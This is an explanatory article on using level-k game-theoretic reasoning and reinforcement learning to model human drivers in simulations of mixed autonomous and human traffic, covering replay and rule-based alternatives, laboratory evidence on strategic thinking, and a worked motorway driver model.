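# Level-k models of human drivers in reinforcement-learning simulations of mixed traffic

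## Why does a simulation of mixed traffic need a model of human drivers?

In mixed traffic, human-driven and autonomous vehicles share the road. Developers of autonomous vehicles do much of their testing in computer simulations of mixed traffic, and often train the driving software there too. The software under test drives one car, called the ego vehicle. The simulation needs a driver model to control all the other cars, and the ego vehicle's results depend heavily on which model is used. For example, a lane change that works among patient drivers may end in a crash among impatient ones. One type of driver model, among several, uses level-k reasoning from behavioural game theory, in which each driver responds to others assumed to think one step less. The simulated drivers are trained to behave this way through reinforcement learning, a form of learning by trial and error.

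### Why road testing is too slow

The usual case for simulation starts from arithmetic. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, asked how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to show that they are no deadlier than people. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. If a vehicle has a fatal failure with probability F in any one mile, it completes n miles without one with probability (1 − F)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that F is no higher than the human rate, a developer needs a clean run so long that a vehicle exactly as dangerous as a human driver would get through it by luck only one time in twenty:

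n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

The calculation assumes that nobody dies during the test, that every mile carries the same risk and that the human benchmark is known exactly. Kalra and Paddock therefore present 275 million miles as a lower bound. With one death, the same binomial reasoning gives a requirement of roughly 435 million miles. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, and an 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement on human drivers would require 11 billion. Reported injuries are about seventy times as common as deaths, so the equivalent test for injuries requires only 3.9 million miles without a reported injury.

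Li, Oyler and colleagues (2016), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions for Verification and Validation*, cited the 275 million miles as a reason to build a traffic simulator, which they filled with level-k drivers. By June 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost the same distance. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than its human benchmark, but says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. Those miles also combine many software and hardware releases. The mileage argument is therefore much weaker for injuries, but it still holds for deaths and for any software version that has not yet been driven, which is the version developers most want to test.

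### Replay, rules and learned drivers

The simplest way to simulate the cars around the ego vehicle is to replay a recording of real traffic. Researchers film a stretch of road, extract each vehicle's path and move the simulated cars along those paths. This reproduces real human driving, including hesitations, but the replayed cars cannot react when the ego vehicle does something that the driver in the recording did not do.

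Suppose that in the recording one car holds 25 metres per second in the right-hand lane of a motorway while another passes it on the left at 30. In the simulation, the software under test controls the slower car and cuts in 20 metres ahead of the faster one. A human driver would see this and slow down, and very gentle braking, at about 0.6 metres per second squared, would be enough to match speeds before the gap closed. The replayed car keeps to 30 metres per second because the recording fixes its position at every instant, and four seconds later it hits the back of the ego vehicle. The simulator logs a crash that hardly any human driver would have caused. Replay can also err in the ego vehicle's favour. If the recorded driver braked to let somebody merge, the replayed car brakes whether anybody merges or not, so the software may get a gap that a human driver would not have left.

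Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ReactSim-Bench*, tested replayed traffic on 2,636 scenes from nuPlan, a large collection of recorded driving. They gave the ego vehicle a plausible path that departed from the recorded one and had everyone else repeat their recorded motion. At least one car collided with the ego vehicle in 83.46% of scenes. They had picked the scenes for conflict, so this figure does not estimate how often replay fails in ordinary driving. *Apollo World* (2026), which describes a large driving simulator, gives a better hint of that. With reactive cars, the share of nominal scenarios passed without a collision rose from 92.32% to 98.94%, so most of the apparent failures went away once the other cars could respond. Some may have gone away because the reactive cars gave way too readily, and the pass rate alone cannot rule that out.

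Some researchers still favor training with replayed traffic, in which the other cars repeat their recorded movements. *DriveMLP* (2026) uses replay because its reward depends on how far the ego vehicle strays from the recorded human driver's path, which is a sensible target only while everyone else behaves as they did in the recording. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) compares replayed and reactive traffic. Training among reactive cars gave results more than 23% better over the first second of driving, while training among replayed cars did better between four and six seconds, especially when the ego vehicle revised its plan every half second. An even mix of the two was the most robust.

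Hand-written rules are the older alternative. The best known is the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for how hard a driver accelerates or brakes behind the car in front, which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, tested against German motorway data. In its common form it reads:

acceleration = a · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (d/s)²]

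d = s₀ + vT + v·Δv / (2√(ab))

Here v is the driver's speed, v₀ their desired speed, s the gap to the car in front and Δv the rate at which they are closing on it. On an empty road the last term of the first line vanishes, and the driver accelerates at up to a, easing off as v approaches v₀. In traffic, braking depends on the ratio of the desired gap d to the actual gap s. The desired gap is the sum of a standstill distance s₀, a time headway T multiplied by speed, and an extra margin when the driver is closing in, which depends on their comfortable braking rate b. Every parameter is easy to interpret, and the braking term prevents collisions in normal use.

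Unlike the replayed car in the cut-in example, an Intelligent Driver Model car reacts, but it brakes much harder than a person, who would only ease off a little. With ordinary motorway values (T of 1.5 seconds, s₀ of 2 metres, a of 1 and b of 2 metres per second squared), the desired gap is about 100 metres and the actual gap is 20. The model squares the ratio of the two, which is five, and gives a deceleration of about 25 metres per second squared, or two and a half times gravity. Tyres can't brake a car that hard, so a simulator has to cap the deceleration.

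*Agents for Traffic Simulation* (Kesting, Treiber and Helbing, 2008) presents MOBIL, the usual rule for lane changes, which bases the decision on accelerations that the car-following formula already supplies. A driver changes lane if two conditions hold: the new follower must not have to brake harder than a set safe limit, and the driver's own gain in acceleration, plus the gains and losses of the affected followers multiplied by a politeness factor, must exceed a threshold. With a politeness factor of zero, the driver is purely selfish but still bound by the safety condition. Because of that condition, a MOBIL driver would never attempt the cut-in above, since the formula predicts that the car behind would have to brake violently. An ego vehicle that trains only among such drivers therefore never learns how to respond when another car cuts in that closely.

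Treiber and colleagues designed their model for another purpose, which it served well. Given only the measured flows and speeds at the two ends of a motorway section up to 13 kilometres long, it broadly reproduced the jams and stop-and-go waves that formed in between. The test did not check whether individual simulated drivers braked when real ones would have. Kesting and colleagues write that collisions do occur in simulations with such models, through numerical instability or because the kinematics make them unavoidable, but that they "do not have explanatory or predictive power".

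Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, find that popular simulators still rely mostly on replay or simple rules, and that the rules reproduce aggregate patterns better than the variety of individual drivers. The third option, a learned policy, is meant to capture more of that variety. A policy gives the probability of each action for each thing a driver might observe. Researchers can fit one to recordings (imitation learning), let copies of it practise against each other (self-play), or train it to earn reward against drivers of a chosen kind, which is the level-k approach. On the scenes that Zhang and colleagues assembled, replay produced 0.98 at-fault collisions with the ego vehicle per scene, while the six learned models, all trained on recordings, produced between 0.14 and 0.62. These rates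 are much lower than replay's but still high, given that the researchers had selected the conflicts as avoidable.

### Reinforcement learning from the driver's seat

In reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a simulated driver's goals but not how to achieve them. At each step, the driver makes an observation, chooses an action, and receives a new observation and a number called the reward. Over many repetitions, training shifts the driver's policy, its rule for choosing actions, towards actions that lead to more reward.

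The motorway driver that Li and colleagues built makes this concrete. Its observation space, the set of things it can perceive, covers the car directly ahead and the nearest cars ahead and behind in each neighbouring lane. For each of these five the driver registers whether the gap is close, nominal or far and whether it is shrinking, stable or growing. It also knows which of three lanes it is in. That makes eleven items with three values each, or 177,147 possible observations. There are seven actions: keep going, accelerate or brake gently, accelerate or brake hard, and change lane to the left or right. The reward at each step is a weighted sum:

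R = w₁c + w₂v + w₃h + w₄e

The term c is −1 if another vehicle enters the rectangular safety margin around the car (a safe-zone violation, which need not be a crash) and 0 otherwise. The term v rises with speed, h ranges from −1 for a close car ahead to +1 for a distant one, and e is a penalty of 1 for an ordinary manoeuvre and 5 for hard braking or hard acceleration. Li and colleagues set w₁ far above the other weights so that no gain in speed outweighs a violation. Different weights would make the modelled driver behave differently.

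A good driver does not grab the largest reward on offer this second. Reinforcement learning therefore maximises the discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9 and one decision per second, a penalty ten seconds away counts for about a third of an immediate one. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the discounted sum that a driver can expect after taking action a in situation s and following a given policy from then on. With the right Q values in hand, choosing well is easy: take the action with the highest value. One standard method, Q-learning, finds them by repeated correction:

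Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

After each step, it adds the reward just received to the discounted value of the best action a′ in the new situation s′, then moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way towards that sum.

Textbook reinforcement learning assumes that the state s contains everything relevant to what happens next, but a driver's observation leaves some of this out. Two drivers may both observe a car ahead at a nominal distance with a stable gap, even though the road beyond that car is clear for one driver and full of stopped traffic for the other. Drivers also can't see whether the driver alongside intends to pull out. The problem is therefore partially observable, and the value that the driver learns for an observation is an average over all the hidden situations that produce it, weighted by how often each came up in training. A memory of the last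 few seconds can improve on this average.

How often each situation comes up depends on the surrounding drivers, whose behaviour is as much a part of the learner's environment as the number of lanes. For the same observed gap, the learner will place a high value on cutting in if these drivers usually brake for it, and a low value if they don't. A trained policy is therefore good or bad only relative to the drivers it was trained with.

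### Faithful to what?

Fidelity, the closeness of simulated drivers to real ones, has two meanings, and a model can be faithful in one sense but not the other. In the first sense, a faithful model assigns a high probability to what a particular human did, given what that human could see at the time. In the second, it produces realistic traffic, with the right distribution of speeds and gaps, frequency of lane changes and formation of jams. The Intelligent Driver Model arguably produces realistic traffic but is much weaker at predicting individual choices. Conversely, a model may predict each next move well from recorded situations, yet drift once its own moves determine what happens next, because small errors lead to situations its data doesn't cover. Rahmani and colleagues describe the underlying distinction as open-loop against closed-loop use. In open-loop use, the model produces a whole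 trajectory from one initial observation, while in closed-loop use it has to respond afresh at every step.

Even in closed-loop simulation, traffic can look realistic only because one model controls every car. Zhang and colleagues tested SMART, a model that generates vehicle movements piece by piece, much as a language model generates text. When SMART controlled every car, including the ego vehicle, they counted 0.0125 at-fault collisions with the ego vehicle per scene. When the ego vehicle followed a path of its own, the count rose to 0.14, about eleven times as many. SMART had been coordinating both sides of each encounter, which is impossible when a simulator tests someone else's driving software. Models that stayed closer to the recorded paths also did not always collide less. MTR deviated from those paths by 2.5 metres on average and CTG by 1.9, but MTR had less than a quarter of CTG's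 collisions once the ego vehicle was independent.

A driver model can be useful for finding faults without being realistic. Simulated drivers that perfectly matched real ones would hardly ever do anything dangerous, so a tester would have to simulate millions of miles to see a rare event. An unusually aggressive driver can expose a flaw in an afternoon, and the flaw is real if a competent car could have avoided the crash. But tests with such drivers don't show how often the car would crash in real traffic. In *Apollo World*, on a set of dense interactions, the ego vehicle collided in 2.1% of cases when the surrounding cars were at their most conservative setting and in 15.6% at their most aggressive. Judging which figure is closer to the truth for a given city requires knowing how people drive there.

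## What is level-k reasoning, and do people reason that way?

A driver's best move depends on what the other drivers will do, and their best moves depend on what that driver will do. Game theorists usually handle this circularity by looking for a set of choices in which each is a best response to the others. Level-k reasoning avoids it by starting with a player who gives no thought to anyone else and adding one step of thinking at a time.

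### From random guesses to zero

A level-0 player follows a fixed rule and makes no attempt to predict the others. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and chooses the best response to that. A level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1, and so on. If U(π, π′) is the reward a player can expect from policy π when all the others follow π′, then for every k from 1 upwards:

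πₖ = the policy π that maximises U(π, πₖ₋₁)

The modeller has to supply π₀, the level-0 policy. Li and colleagues illustrate levels 0 and 1 with a driver who sees an obstacle ahead. At level 0, the driver brakes hard without considering the car behind. At level 1, the driver assumes that the person behind will also only brake, perhaps too late, and so changes lane instead.

The standard example is a game called "guess 2/3 of the average". Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players guess at random, their average is 50, so a level-1 player guesses two-thirds of that, or about 33. A level-2 player expects everyone else to say 33 and guesses 22, and a level-3 player guesses 15. In general, level k guesses 50 · (2/3)ᵏ, which first falls below 1 at level 10.

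In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own choice. The only equilibrium in this game is for everyone to guess zero, because if anyone guesses higher, whoever guessed highest would have had a better chance with a lower number. Level-k players, like equilibrium players, choose the best response to what they expect the others to do. Equilibrium players predict each other correctly, but a level-k player does so only if the others happen to be exactly one level down. Level-0 players need not exist. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2012), a survey of the field, treats level 0 as something that level-1 players imagine, and that level-2 players imagine level-1 players imagining.

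It may seem odd that a level-2 player should expect only level-1 players and nobody more naive. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, let each player expect a mixture of all the lower levels. They assume that the share of players who think k steps follows a Poisson distribution:

f(k) = e^(−τ) · τᵏ / k!

The single parameter τ is the average number of steps, and a value of about 1.5 fits many games. The population is then 22% level 0, 33% level 1, 25% level 2, 13% level 3 and 7% higher. Players know the relative sizes of the groups below them but overlook everyone at their own level or above. A level-2 player therefore expects 40% level-0 and 60% level-1 players, predicts an average of 40 and guesses about 27, instead of the 22 that level-k predicts. Players who think further have more accurate beliefs under this model, whereas in pure level-k their beliefs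 can be less accurate, since a level-5 player expects everyone else to be level 4 and such players are rare.

### Two cars and one gap

Suppose that a car on a slip road and a car on the main road are about to reach the same spot. The merging driver can go or wait, and the main-road driver can keep speed or yield. They choose once, at the same moment. Each cell of the table gives the merging driver's payoff first:

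| | Main road keeps speed | Main road yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Merger goes** | −10, −10 | 2, 0 |
| **Merger waits** | 0, 2 | −1, −1 |

If the drivers crash, each loses 10. A driver who gets through first gains 2, and one who lets the other car through scores 0. If both hold back, each loses 1 for the delay.

If level-0 drivers carry on regardless, the merging driver goes and the main-road driver keeps speed. A level-1 merging driver expects the other car to keep speed, which would give −10 for going and 0 for waiting, so it waits. A level-1 main-road driver expects the merging driver to go, and yields for the same reason. A level-2 merging driver expects the other car to yield, which would give 2 for going and −1 for waiting, so it goes. A level-2 main-road driver expects the merging driver to wait, and keeps speed. Level-3 drivers expect the other driver not to give way, so they wait or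 yield, as level-1 drivers do.

The outcome depends on both drivers' levels. Two level-1 drivers both hesitate, because each makes room for the other. Two level-2 drivers crash, because each is certain that the other will give way. When a level-2 driver meets a level-1 driver, the level-2 driver goes first and the cars pass smoothly, whichever of them is merging. A level-3 driver also interacts smoothly with a level-2 driver, but hesitates with a level-1 driver despite reasoning two steps further.

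So drivers don't become steadily bolder or better as their level rises. Which levels are bold and which are cautious also depends entirely on how level 0 behaves. If level-0 drivers waited and yielded, level-1 drivers would push on, and every later level would flip as well. More troubling, the penalty for a crash has no influence on the level-2 driver, who is sure that there won't be one. With a penalty of 10,000 instead of 10, two level-2 drivers would still collide. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of insensitivity to payoffs is a drawback of level-k models, and suggest that adding random errors, with errors that lose more payoff being less likely, would partly fix it.

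The merging game has two Nash equilibria in which nobody randomises. Either the merger goes and the main-road driver yields, or the merger waits and the main-road driver keeps speed. Both are smooth, but the drivers can't tell from the payoffs which one to expect. In a third equilibrium, each driver pushes on with probability 3/13, or about 23%, which makes pushing on and holding back equally good on average. Such drivers would pass smoothly in 36% of encounters, both hesitate in 59% and crash in 5%. They would push on less often if crashes were worse, and only 0.3% of the time if the payoff for a crash were −1,000.

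A Stackelberg game removes the ambiguity by giving one player the first move. The leader commits to a choice, and the follower sees it and chooses the best response. If the merging driver leads, they go, because the main-road driver then prefers yielding to crashing. If the main-road driver leads, they keep their speed and the merging driver waits. Every encounter goes smoothly in the model, but the modeller has to say who leads, and on a real slip road the two drivers may be contesting that. Economists have met the same difficulty with firms. In *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Behavior in the Action Commitment Game*, Carvalho and Santos-Pinto (2013) studied two competitors who choose when to commit as well as how much to produce. With a realistic average number of thinking steps, their model ruled out the Stackelberg outcome.

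Li and colleagues raised a more practical objection, that Stackelberg solutions become hard to compute with more than three players, especially over many moves. In a level-k model, the modeller has already fixed the other drivers' behaviour, so each driver only has to solve their own problem. Li and colleagues' simulator handled scenarios with up to 30 vehicles.

In the cognitive hierarchy, the level-2 merger behaves differently. With τ at 1.5, this driver assumes a 40% chance that the other driver is level-0 and will keep speed. Going then has an expected payoff of −2.8 and waiting −0.6, so the merger waits, as do mergers at levels 3 and 4. But if level-0 drivers choose at random, the chance of meeting a car that keeps speed drops to 20%, and the level-2 merger goes. Whether two drivers above level 0 will collide therefore depends on how many level-0 drivers they expect to meet.

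### What people do in the laboratory

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran the guessing game in a classroom with groups of 15 to 18 people and a prize of 20 Deutschmarks, then about $13. The target was two-thirds of the average for 67 people, half the average for 48, and four-thirds for 51. In the two-thirds game, first guesses averaged 36.7 and nobody chose zero. In the half and two-thirds games, almost half of the first guesses were close to the level-1 or level-2 number, and across all three games only 6 to 10% were at level 3 or beyond. The clusters of guesses moved when the target changed, as they should if people start at 50 and reason level by level. Reasoning further would not have helped in the two-thirds game, because the best guess given everyone else's was about 25, which is close to level 2.

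However, a single guess is weak evidence of how someone reached it. A person might notice that no guess above 67 makes sense, assume that the others' guesses will be spread evenly below that, and take two-thirds of the average, 33. The answer is 22, the same as at level 2, but this person started by ruling out bad choices and never imagined a level-1 player.

Experiments with many games per person can separate such explanations. In *On Players Models of Other Players* (1995), Stahl and Wilson had people play a series of symmetric games with three options each, and sorted them by the model of other players that best explained their choices. Crawford and colleagues report that 38 of the 40 participants fitted one type with at least 90% probability. Nine were level 1, six were level 0, five played the Nash equilibrium and only one was level 2. The largest group, with 17, were "worldly" players,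 who best-respond to a mixture of level-1 and equilibrium players. In a similar experiment a year earlier, Stahl and Wilson did not include the worldly type and counted 18 level-2 players. Crawford and colleagues suspect that the worldly type overfits the data because it has many adjustable parameters. They may be right, but the two results show that the number of level-2 players can depend heavily on which other types the researcher includes.

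In 2006, Costa-Gomes and Crawford published cleaner evidence from an experiment in which 88 people each played 16 two-person guessing games without feedback. Each player had their own target and permitted range. Suppose you may guess between 300 and 500 and want to hit 0.7 times your partner's number, while your partner may guess between 100 and 900 and wants to hit 1.5 times yours. At level 1, you expect your partner to guess 500 on average, so you guess 350. At level 2 you guess 420, and in equilibrium 500. Over 16 such games, each type of player would guess a distinctive series of numbers. Of the 88 people, 43 matched one type's guesses almost exactly in at least seven games: 20 were level 1, 12 were level 2, three were level 3 and eight played the equilibrium. The rest fit the types less closely, and after a stricter test the researchers left 33 of the 88 unclassified.

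As an illustration, suppose drivers in the merging game came in the same proportions as the 35 level-k players, 20 to 12 to 3, and met at random. They would pass smoothly in 45% of encounters, both hesitate in 43% and crash in 12%. They would coordinate more often than the randomising equilibrium drivers, who did so in 36% of encounters. Crawford and colleagues find the same advantage in a similar game about entering a market, where it arises because some players correctly anticipate others who think less. In their game, though, all failures to coordinate are equally bad. In the merging game, some failures are crashes, and the mixture of levels produces more than twice as many crashes as the equilibrium drivers.

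In *Comparing Models of Strategic Thinking*, Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Iriberri (2009) studied how people responded the first time they played coordination games, which resemble merging more than a guessing contest does. Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models usually fitted the responses better than logit quantal response equilibrium, in which players expect one another to make mistakes, but to make serious ones less often.

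How deeply people think also varies with who they are, which game they are playing and how much they can win. When Camerer and colleagues estimated τ separately for 60 games, the median was 1.55 and the middle half of the estimates ran from about 1 to 2.2. In guessing games alone, they estimated about 0.1 for students at a community college, 1.0 for company chief executives and 3.7 for game theorists. Raising the prize from $1 to $4 in one version roughly doubled the estimate. An average of 1.5 is a sensible first guess for an unfamiliar game, but it is much better to measure the people in question.

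There is less agreement about what players believe. A Poisson distribution with τ at 1.5 makes more than a fifth of the population level 0, but Crawford and colleagues find that estimates which allow properly for mistakes put that share at or near zero. Costa-Gomes and Crawford also recorded which payoff information people looked up before choosing. People made the limited searches that pure level-k needs, which counts against the cognitive hierarchy. In *Testing Cognitive Hierarchy Assumptions*, Fragiadakis, Kovaliukaite and Rojo Arjona (2017) asked people to predict how earlier participants had played. Many expected a handful of naive players alongside others who best-respond to them, which favours the cognitive hierarchy. Neither model easily explains a result that Crawford and colleagues report from Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker. In 14 games, most people stated the beliefs of a level-2 player,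 who expects level-1 opponents, but most of their choices were those of level 1, so they weren't best-responding to their stated beliefs.

### Does it survive practice?

These experiments mainly show how people respond to a game that is new to them, but someone who has driven for ten years has merged thousands of times. Crawford and colleagues recommend level-k for modeling first responses, and accept that people tend to converge on an equilibrium with enough experience of similar games.

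Nagel's groups played four rounds, and their guesses fell quickly. In one two-thirds session, the median went from 35 to 3. But the players did not seem to reason more deeply, because the most common guess was still about two steps of reasoning from the previous round's average. Nagel preferred a simple explanation, in which people adjust in whichever direction would have worked better last time. That rule requires no model of other people, and it accounted for 73% of the changes. A more complex explanation is that practice changes the starting point but not the number of steps. This would suit driving, since an experienced driver would begin from how people usually behave at a junction and think a step or two from there.

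The closest thing to a field test is a study by Goldfarb and Xiao, which Crawford and colleagues describe. It examined how managers at American telephone companies decided which local markets to enter after Congress opened those markets to competition in 1996. A cognitive hierarchy model fitted the 1998 decisions much better than an equilibrium model did, but it fitted the 2002 decisions only slightly better.

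The merging game has more than one equilibrium that practised drivers might settle on. On many roads a priority rule determines which one, in which the merging driver waits and the main-road driver keeps speed. Drivers who trust that rule don't need to work out what the other is thinking. Level-k reasoning seems more plausible where the rule no longer works, as in a dense queue where somebody has to let somebody in, or where drivers meet a vehicle whose habits they haven't learned. Autonomous vehicles are still unfamiliar to most people, which is a fair argument for using level-k in mixed traffic, though it will weaken as people get used to these cars.

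Real drivers can also change their minds partway through a maneuver. A level-2 merger who sees that the other car isn't slowing usually has a second or two to give up, so the 12% crash rate above, which comes from a one-move game, is a poor estimate for real drivers. A person's level also may not be a lasting trait. Crawford and colleagues cite experiments in which a person's level in one type of game was only weakly or moderately related to their level in another, so a simulator that gives each driver a permanent level goes beyond the laboratory evidence. That evidence makes it likely that people think only a few steps ahead and that they differ in how many, but testing whether this holds for driving requires data from recorded traffic.

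### From cockpits to cars

The idea came to driving from aviation. When two aircraft get dangerously close, a collision-avoidance system in the cockpit advises each pilot what to do. The system works only if pilots comply, but they rarely carry out the recommended manoeuvre perfectly, and they also weigh their instruments and what they see through the window. In *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters*, Lee and Wolpert (2011) modelled such encounters as a "semi network-form game", which combines game theory with a Bayes net, a diagram of which uncertain quantities depend on which others. The net covers the aircraft, the instruments and the advice, and the pilots are players who reason about one another to a limited depth.

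Near-collisions in the air suit a theory of first responses fairly well, since few pilots have much practice at them. Merging on a motorway is a harder case for the theory. Yildiz and colleagues developed the pilot models further, and Yildiz then joined Li and colleagues to build the traffic simulator. They describe its core ideas as similar to semi network-form games and point to an earlier version with 50 players. A motorway drive involves hundreds of choices in a row, too many to list in a payoff table, so they used reinforcement learning to find each level's best response.

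## How does reinforcement learning turn a reasoning level into a driver?

A level-k driver on a motorway needs a policy that covers every situation it might meet and earns the most reward when all other drivers are at level k − 1. Nobody can work out this policy by hand, so reinforcement learning approximates it by training a simulated driver on a road full of level-(k − 1) drivers.

### One learner at a time

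Albaba and Yildiz (2019), in *Modeling Cyber-Physical Human Systems*, a review of such models for cars and aircraft, set out the general procedure:

1. Write a level-0 policy by hand, usually a few rules about when to brake.
2. Fill the simulated road with level-0 drivers and add one ego vehicle with an untrained policy.
3. Train the ego vehicle by reinforcement learning until its average reward stops rising.
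4. Freeze the trained policy and save it as level 1.
5. Give every surrounding driver the level-1 policy, add a new untrained ego vehicle and train it. The result is level 2.
6. Repeat until the highest level wanted.

Freezing the other drivers' policies makes crowded roads manageable. Suppose that 126 drivers share a road and each has seven possible actions. At every time step there are 7¹²⁶, or about 10¹⁰⁶, combinations of actions, and the best choice for each driver depends on what the others do. In the level-k procedure, 125 of those drivers already have a finished policy, so the learner can treat them as part of an environment that reacts to it, and only its own policy is unknown. The computer still has to pick an action for each of the other cars, but that work grows in proportion to the number of cars. Because all drivers at one level share a policy, three levels take three training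 runs however many cars there are. Albaba and Yildiz describe models with 125 drivers and, in aviation, 180 pilots.

Freezing also keeps the learner's task fixed. If the surrounding drivers changed during training, the learner's earlier value estimates would describe drivers who no longer existed. Some developers accept this. *DriveZero* (2026) describes a training system for driving software in which the policy under training can also control some of the background cars, so the traffic changes along with the learner. This also leaves only one policy to compute, so level-k is not the only tractable approach. But freezing produces a set of distinct, finished drivers that a tester can later mix in any proportion. Such a set is still unusual. Rahmani and colleagues find that reinforcement learning for mixed traffic mostly trains the ego vehicle and does little to produce varied drivers around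 it.

### Three lanes and a table of values

The motorway driver that Li and colleagues built in 2016, with its five visible cars, 177,147 possible observations and seven actions, is the simplest full example. Its level-0 policy looks only at the car directly ahead. Albaba and Yildiz (2020), in *Driver Modeling through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Behavioral Game Theory*, used nearly the same rule for a larger model. The table gives both, with the year where they differ:

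| Gap to the car ahead | Shrinking | Stable | Growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Close** | Brake hard | Brake gently | Keep speed |
| **Nominal** | Brake gently | Keep speed | 2016: keep speed; 2020: accelerate |
| **Far** | 2016: keep speed; 2020: accelerate | 2016: keep speed; 2020: accelerate | 2016: keep speed; 2020: accelerate |

Drivers following either rule never change lanes. The 2016 drivers also never accelerate, so traffic made up entirely of them can only slow down, while the 2020 drivers speed up again when the road ahead clears.

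Li and colleagues count a gap of up to 21 metres as close, up to 42 as nominal and up to 63 as far. The driver sees nothing beyond that and treats an empty position as a car that is far away and receding. They chose 21 metres so that hard braking would still be enough in the worst case. All cars drive at between 62 and 98 kilometres per hour, so one can approach another at no more than 10 metres per second. Hard braking slows a car by 5 metres per second every second. In the simulator's one-second steps, the cars come 10 metres closer, then another 5, and then stop closing. That leaves 6 metres, the length of the safety margin around a car.

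The reward is a weighted sum of terms for safety, speed, headway and effort, with weights of 10,000, 5, 1 and 1. The speed term is the difference between the driver's speed and 80 kilometres per hour (22.2 metres per second), divided by 2.5. Take a driver at 90 kilometres per hour, or 25 metres per second, with a car ahead at a nominal distance, which makes the headway term zero. If the driver keeps this speed and nothing goes wrong, the reward for the step is:

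R = 10,000 · 0 + 5 · (25 − 22.2)/2.5 + 1 · 0 + 1 · 0 ≈ 5.6

Gentle braking would reduce the speed to 22.5 metres per second and carry an effort penalty of one point, for a reward of about −0.4. Hard braking would reduce the speed to 20 metres per second and carry a penalty of five points, for a reward of about −9.4. A safe-zone violation would lower the reward to nearly −10,000.

These weights describe a driver who strongly avoids violations but hardly minds tailgating as such. Gentle braking loses 6 points in the first second, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a violation by more than 0.06 percentage points. Even if the driver then stayed at the lower speed for 20 seconds, the threshold would only be about 1 percentage point. A perfect run of 200 seconds, at top speed on an open road, earns 2,200 points, less than a quarter of the penalty for one violation. By contrast, the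 whole difference between a close car ahead and a distant one is worth only 2 points, the same as driving 1 metre per second faster. If the trained driver keeps its distance, it does so mainly because short gaps tend to end in violations.

Li and colleagues used a hand-written rule as well as the reward to keep the driver safe. The rule removes the option of changing lane when a car in the target lane is alongside, or is close and getting closer. This speeds up training, since the driver doesn't have to learn by trial and error that such moves are bad. It also means that some of the trained driver's good behaviour comes from the rule rather than from learning.

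Because drivers see only part of the traffic, Li and colleagues replaced ordinary Q-learning with an algorithm that Jaakkola and colleagues designed in 1994 for partially observable problems. It maximises the average reward per step, R̄, instead of a discounted sum. After every step, it updates the value of taking action a after observation m:

Q(m, a) ← (1 − χ/K) · Q(m, a) + β · (R − R̄)

Here χ is 1 if the driver has just taken that action after that observation and 0 otherwise, and K counts how often this has happened. The difference R − R̄ measures how much better than average the latest step was. The factor β sets how much credit this observation and action receive. It rises when they occur and fades afterwards, so a lane change gains value if it leads to several seconds of above-average reward, even when that reward comes later. The algorithm also keeps a value V(m) for each observation,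 regardless of the action that follows.

The policy then changes slowly. If the best action after some observation has a higher value than the observation itself, the program adds 0.01 to the probability of that action and rescales all seven probabilities to sum to one. An untrained driver picks each action with probability 14.3%. One update raises the favoured action to 15.1%, and 216 consecutive updates of the same action raise it to 90%.

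Jaakkola's algorithm provably reaches at least a local maximum, which is a policy that no small adjustment can improve. A very different policy might still do better. Training therefore produces a good response to level 0, but not necessarily the best response, which is how the theory defines level 1.

*Game-Theoretic and Set-Based Methods for Safe Autonomous Vehicles on Shared Roads* (Li, 2021), the lead researcher's doctoral thesis, describes the training in more detail. The cars drive round a one-kilometre loop, so they keep meeting. Each episode starts with a random number of cars, up to 30, so the driver experiences both empty and crowded roads. An episode lasts at most 200 seconds and ends early if the ego vehicle's safety margin overlaps with another car's. Training ran for about 50,000 episodes, or at most 10 million steps. The driver has 177,147 possible observations with seven actions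 each, which makes 1.24 million values to estimate. Each value therefore gets at most eight visits on average, with far more for common situations and hardly any for rare ones.

Li and colleagues had the trained driver take the level-0 action whenever it faced an observation it had encountered too rarely in training. This is a sensible precaution, but it means that a level-2 driver in an unusual emergency may not be reasoning at level 2.

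### What five visible cars leave out

A driver in this model sees no further than the neighbouring lanes, so on a three-lane road, drivers in the left-hand and right-hand lanes can't see each other. If both decide to move into the middle lane at the same moment, neither gets any warning. Li and colleagues saw such conflicts when they tested other driving software in their simulator. More training can't fix this, because a driver who can't see the other car can only learn how risky the move is on average.

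Albaba and Yildiz gave their drivers a view two lanes to each side on a five-lane road. A driver in the middle lane sees up to nine cars: one ahead in its own lane, and one ahead and one behind in each of the other four. With three categories for the gap and three for its trend, each visible car can be in nine states. The number of possible observations grows accordingly:

five visible cars, five lanes: 9⁵ · 5 = 295,245

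nine visible cars, five lanes: 9⁹ · 5 = 1,937,102,445

Four more cars multiply the number of possible observations by 9⁴, or 6,561. A table with seven actions for every observation would hold 13.6 billion values. At four bytes each, they would take up 54 gigabytes, and the researchers' computer had 32 gigabytes of memory. More memory would not have helped much, because they trained each level for only 5,000 episodes of up to 100 steps. A driver could meet at most 500,000 observations, or 0.026% of the total, so nearly every row of the table would have stayed blank.

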